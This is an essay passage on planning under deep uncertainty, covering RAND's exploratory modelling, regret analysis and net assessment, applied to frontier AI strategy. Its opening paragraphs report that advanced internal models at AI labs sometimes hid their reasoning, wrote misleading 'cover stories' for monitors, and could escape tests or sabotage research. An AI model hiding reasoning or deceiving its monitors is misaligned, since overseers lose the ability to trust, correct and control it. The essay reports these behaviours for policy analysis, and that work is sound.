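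*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that in November many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

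OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. It also pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is an important objection to reserving future models for the companies' own use, which some insiders were discussing. A model that never leaves the company can still escape a test or sabotage research, and fewer outsiders could notice.

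Two dozen sources cannot show how common these fears are among thousands of employees, especially since worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Readers also cannot check what the sources saw. When an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, other mathematicians could verify the proof without access to the model. Outsiders have no comparable way to verify that a model cannot be contained.

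Some staff have expressed their fears under their own names, which few officials with private doubts about Vietnam did while still in office. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him without resigning. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who said that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. This may be because senior staff know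 more, but people already worried about AI may also have been among the first to join.

General warnings harm a company less than evidence of particular failures, and may even advertise how powerful its products are. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, acknowledged that the company still had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public, and told Axios that he wanted one.

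Insiders and officials say they cannot stop because their rivals would continue, and this belief may be the closest parallel to the missile gap. The researcher Fortune quotes said companies kept building partly because they feared "less responsible" competitors. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said the United States could not pause because China would not. Anthropic and OpenAI can watch each other's releases, so they have good evidence that they are competing. The evidence that China would refuse to slow down is much weaker, and a company's safety researchers are no better placed to judge it than RAND's economists were to count Soviet missiles.

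## Methods for deciding when the model cannot be trusted

Analysts who cannot check an assumption can still find out whether a decision depends on it. Wohlstetter's air-base team did this when it tested bomber forces against hypothetical Soviet attacks of several sizes. From the 1980s, cheaper computing let RAND researchers try thousands of cases instead of a handful. Other analysts looked for safeguards such as professional standards and rival teams.

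### Running a model thousands of times

During the Falklands War of 1982, some researchers at RAND who distrusted its elaborate combat simulations challenged the modellers to predict the outcome. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and the British ships would take weeks to arrive. The modellers refused, saying their simulations provided insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what insight was worth from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

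In 1993, Steven Bankes of RAND described what he called exploratory modelling, in which analysts use a model to work out what follows from many different sets of assumptions. They can do this with a model that nobody can validate, but they should not treat such a model as a substitute for the real world. The method suits what Davis (2012) calls deep uncertainty, when analysts do not know which model is right, how likely each outcome is, or how to value the outcomes.

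Paul Davis, a RAND researcher and former Pentagon official, illustrates the idea with two strategies and two uncertain factors, such as warning time and the size of the enemy force. Both strategies succeed in the planners' standard case. When the two factors vary, one strategy fails in most combinations, while the other still has a chance in many. An analyst who ran only the standard case would see no difference. Davis also thinks that showing policymakers a list of assumptions is not enough, because they may find every assumption reasonable and still have no plan for what to do if one is false.

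Pentagon planners relied on standard cases for decades. *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S* (Davis, 2010) calls it an "analytic atrocity" to use best estimates when the uncertainties are profound. The official scenario was usually one that "a well-meaning committee" had agreed on, rather than the most likely war or a cautious worst case. Around 1980 many analysts recommended eliminating light divisions because mechanised ones did better in simulated wars in central Europe. Planners for the Persian Gulf concentrated so heavily on a Soviet attack that they were unprepared when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. The models also tended to leave out morale and leadership because nobody could measure them, which amounted to assuming they had no effect.

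Robert Lempert and other RAND researchers built a fuller procedure, robust decision making, on exploratory modelling. Analysts start with the policies, instead of first agreeing on how likely each future is and then ranking the policies. They run each policy through a large set of futures, search the results for the conditions under which it fails, revise it and run it again. They look for a robust policy, one that does tolerably well compared with the alternatives in most of the futures. Such a policy may include warning signs to watch for and steps to take if they appear.

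In 2000 David Robalino and Lempert used an early version of the method to compare carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they used it to generate 1,611 futures. All of them reproduced economic history from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Taxes alone worked best if new technology spread easily and climate change did little damage, but even then they were only slightly better than taxes combined with subsidies. In the other futures, the combination was better. This comparison covered only six of the 30 inputs, so the researchers had a computer search the others for futures that would overturn the conclusion, and it found none.

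RAND later applied the method to much larger problems. Lempert (2016) describes a study that tested a river-management plan against 24,000 possible futures, using 26 measures of performance. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) used the method to help the Pentagon decide which munitions to buy.

### Regret

A policy's regret in a given future is how much less it achieves than the best available policy would have. Suppose a government can accelerate AI development, restrict it, or prepare, which means letting development continue while paying for inspections and emergency plans. The payoffs below are invented, and regret is in brackets.

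| | Slow progress, low danger | Slow progress, high danger | Fast progress, low danger | Fast progress, high danger | Average payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed probability (per cent) | 40 | 20 | 35 | 5 | | |
| Accelerate | 60 (0) | 30 (10) | 100 (0) | −100 (140) | 60 | 140 |
| Restrict | 20 (40) | 40 (0) | 10 (90) | 40 (0) | 21.5 | 90 |
| Prepare | 50 (10) | 40 (0) | 70 (30) | 0 (40) | 52.5 | 40 |

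The best policy in the table depends on the decision rule. Accelerating has the highest expected value, meaning the average payoff weighted by probability. Preparing has the smallest maximum regret. Restricting has the best worst-case payoff, at 10 points, compared with 0 for preparing and −100 for accelerating.

The government could also treat all four futures as equally likely. Preparing would then be the best option, with an average of 40. But *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a set of lecture notes, points out that equal weights are themselves an assumption. Splitting one future into two versions would double its weight.

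The table is more useful for showing what the choice depends on. If the total probability of fast progress stays at 40 per cent, preparing becomes a better choice than accelerating once the chance of fast and dangerous progress exceeds about 11 per cent. Advisers who put that chance at 3 and 8 per cent do not need to settle their disagreement, because accelerating is better at both figures. They do need to settle it if their estimates are 5 and 20 per cent, because preparing is better at 20.

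### Craft, diagnosis and rival teams

Running a model many times does not help if it leaves out what matters. The statistician Giandomenico Majone and Edward Quade, who had taught systems analysis at RAND, took up this problem in *Pitfalls of Analysis* (1980). They treated analysis as a craft. Nobody can prove a policy analysis true as mathematicians prove a theorem, but experienced practitioners can judge whether it is adequate for its purpose. Doctors judge a colleague's treatment in much the same way, without relying only on whether the patient recovered. An important test is whether the analyst avoided pitfalls, the plausible mistakes common in the field.

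One of their examples is a study of pollution in the Delaware estuary. The engineers measured water quality by dissolved oxygen, as their profession usually did, and the economists accepted this without question. The study therefore compared ways of raising oxygen in the most polluted stretch, although the authors saw no reason to think this would make the river better for recreation. In a weapons study, an arbitrary limit on casualties led to solutions that spent $100 million to save one more life, when the same money could probably have saved many more elsewhere.

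In *Beware the Pitfalls*, Majone and Quade (1980) also warn against treating numerical results as facts instead of evidence. They admit that avoiding pitfalls guarantees only a minimum standard. Their approach also depends on who judges the work. The Delaware engineers followed the standards of their craft, and another sanitary engineer might well have approved of their work.

Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015, gave up the idea of a single score. A net assessment compares two sides' forces in some area, such as a land war in central Europe, including trends, weaknesses and differences in how each side would fight. It is meant to identify problems and opportunities for officials, who then choose the remedy. In *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (2017), Barry Watts, who had worked for Marshall, traces this approach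 partly to RAND's early trouble with criteria. He argues that no general method exists for choosing the right criterion and that the choice is always partly subjective.

Watts's account of the Battle of the Atlantic shows how a total can mislead. In November 1942 German submarines sank nearly 730,000 tons of Allied shipping, and Germany lost only 13 submarines. Many observers, including Patrick Blackett, concluded that Germany had come close to cutting Britain's supply line. Watts thinks the evidence does not support this conclusion and that the monthly totals do little to explain why the Allies won. He acknowledges that he did not choose his cases at random, but a few cases that need different criteria are enough to show that no single criterion always works.

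A diagnosis without a score is harder to check than a forecast, and most of Marshall's assessments were secret. An independent rival team can help check an assessment by starting from different premises. The CIA's Team B experiment shows the risk of choosing a team for its opinions, since that panel replaced one doubtful assumption with another. A rival analysis is most useful when both teams have the same data and must say in advance what evidence would show that they are wrong.

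### Do these methods improve decisions?

There is little evidence that these methods improve decisions. Much of the case for robust decision making comes from studies by its developers. They credit it with helping the rival users of the Colorado River agree on where their plans were vulnerable, but nobody knows what those users would have agreed without it. Researchers have also tested some of the tools in laboratory experiments and with working officials, but the developers say much more testing is needed. Davis's examples show that relying on one scenario could be damaging, but not that a wider analysis would have persuaded the Pentagon to prepare for Iraq. He reports that organisations resisted such analysis even after senior officials asked for it.

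The evidence is better for training forecasters and scoring their predictions. Welton Chang and colleagues found in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent in four years of tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. They could measure the improvement because the tournaments had many questions, a control group and clear answers. Decisions about nuclear war or advanced AI have none of these, and a more accurate forecast does not guarantee a better decision.

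### Six AI strategies and eight worlds

RAND has brought some of this thinking to AI. The six archetypal strategies that Mazarr and Agachi compare each have a different aim, according to Pascal, in *RAND's Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a summary written by ChatGPT:

- keep the American lead in AI technology;
- spread the use of AI through the American economy;
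- make the United States the hub of the world's AI networks;
- make AI safe and aligned at home;
- share the benefits among Americans;
- share them with the rest of the world.

This is the criterion problem again, because nobody can rank the six by a single number without first deciding how much technological leadership is worth compared with safety or shared prosperity. Comparing them can at least force a government to say what it wants. Strictly, a "no-regret" step of the kind Mazarr and Agachi recommend would have to be the best option in every future, and none of the policies in the table above is. It is more realistic to look for a cheap measure that is worth having in every future.

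*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to Lempert's method. It tests American strategy against eight possible worlds, defined by three questions with two answers each. Those who prioritize frontier research assume that breakthroughs will be hard to copy, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume they will be easy to copy. Officials can discuss eight worlds, but ten such questions would produce 1,024, which is too many to discuss.

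RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* recommends humility about competing strategies and readiness to change plans as events unfold, although its title sounds like advice to choose by the worst case. Davis (1989) proposed a similar approach in *National Security Planning in an Era of Uncertainty*, six weeks before the Berlin Wall opened. His plan had a core strategy for the expected future, a second strategy to influence how that future developed, and a hedge in case he was wrong.

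Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies during an imagined crisis, are another way to explore. The AI Futures Project held about 25 while writing *AI 2027*. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported, based on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, that races between developers had destabilising effects. Players can discover that they lack a procedure or have overlooked an option. But the share of games that end badly is not an estimate of how likely a bad outcome is, because it depends on the rules and the players. Even a good game may not change policy, as the SIGMA games on Vietnam showed.

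Published code lets outsiders do exploratory modelling themselves, as titotal did with *AI 2027*'s timeline model. Majone and Quade complained that outsiders could seldom reproduce the results of large models, and that even an expert could not digest complete documentation. Publishing the code solves only the first problem, because reading it still takes time. The AI Futures Project also scores its old predictions, so readers can judge how far to trust its short-term forecasts. A government would then need to test its policies against the whole range of plausible dates to see which fail if AI arrives early and which fail if it arrives late.

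### Objections

The analyst still chooses which futures to consider. If the analyst in the example leaves out fast and dangerous progress, accelerating has a maximum regret of only 10 points and becomes the most robust choice. RAND's 1956 study of bomber protection had this weakness, because it left out a small Soviet missile force. In *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a forum discussion, a defender of these methods concedes that the objection is justified, but replies that analysts have methods for finding relevant scenarios and should avoid wildly unrealistic worst cases. That helps with futures somebody has imagined, but a computer that combines 30 uncertain inputs in millions of ways will not add an input the modeller never thought of.

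Which option does better also depends on how much regret a government considers tolerable. If the limit is 40 points, preparing is tolerable in all four futures and accelerating in three. If the limit is 10, accelerating is still tolerable in three, but preparing in only two.

Seeking robustness can also favour inaction. Almost any expensive precaution looks wasteful in a future where the danger never appears, so officials who insist on a policy that does well in every future may never take precautions. They can correct for this by including "do nothing" among the policies they compare and counting its regret in the same way. A bias towards compromise is harder to correct. The middle option is not always safe, because a half-built missile defence or a weakly enforced treaty may cost nearly as much as the full version and achieve very little.

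Some choices also need a best guess about how likely each future is. If the chance of fast and dangerous progress were one in a million, analysts following the rule of least maximum regret would still choose to prepare, even though preparing would lose about 14 points on average. Few people would give up that much to guard against so remote a danger. Analysts can avoid this result by excluding very unlikely futures, but then they are using probabilities. A company that has finished training a model has the same problem. It can delay the release and run more tests, but each month it has to decide whether the remaining danger is small enough, which requires some idea of how likely the danger is.
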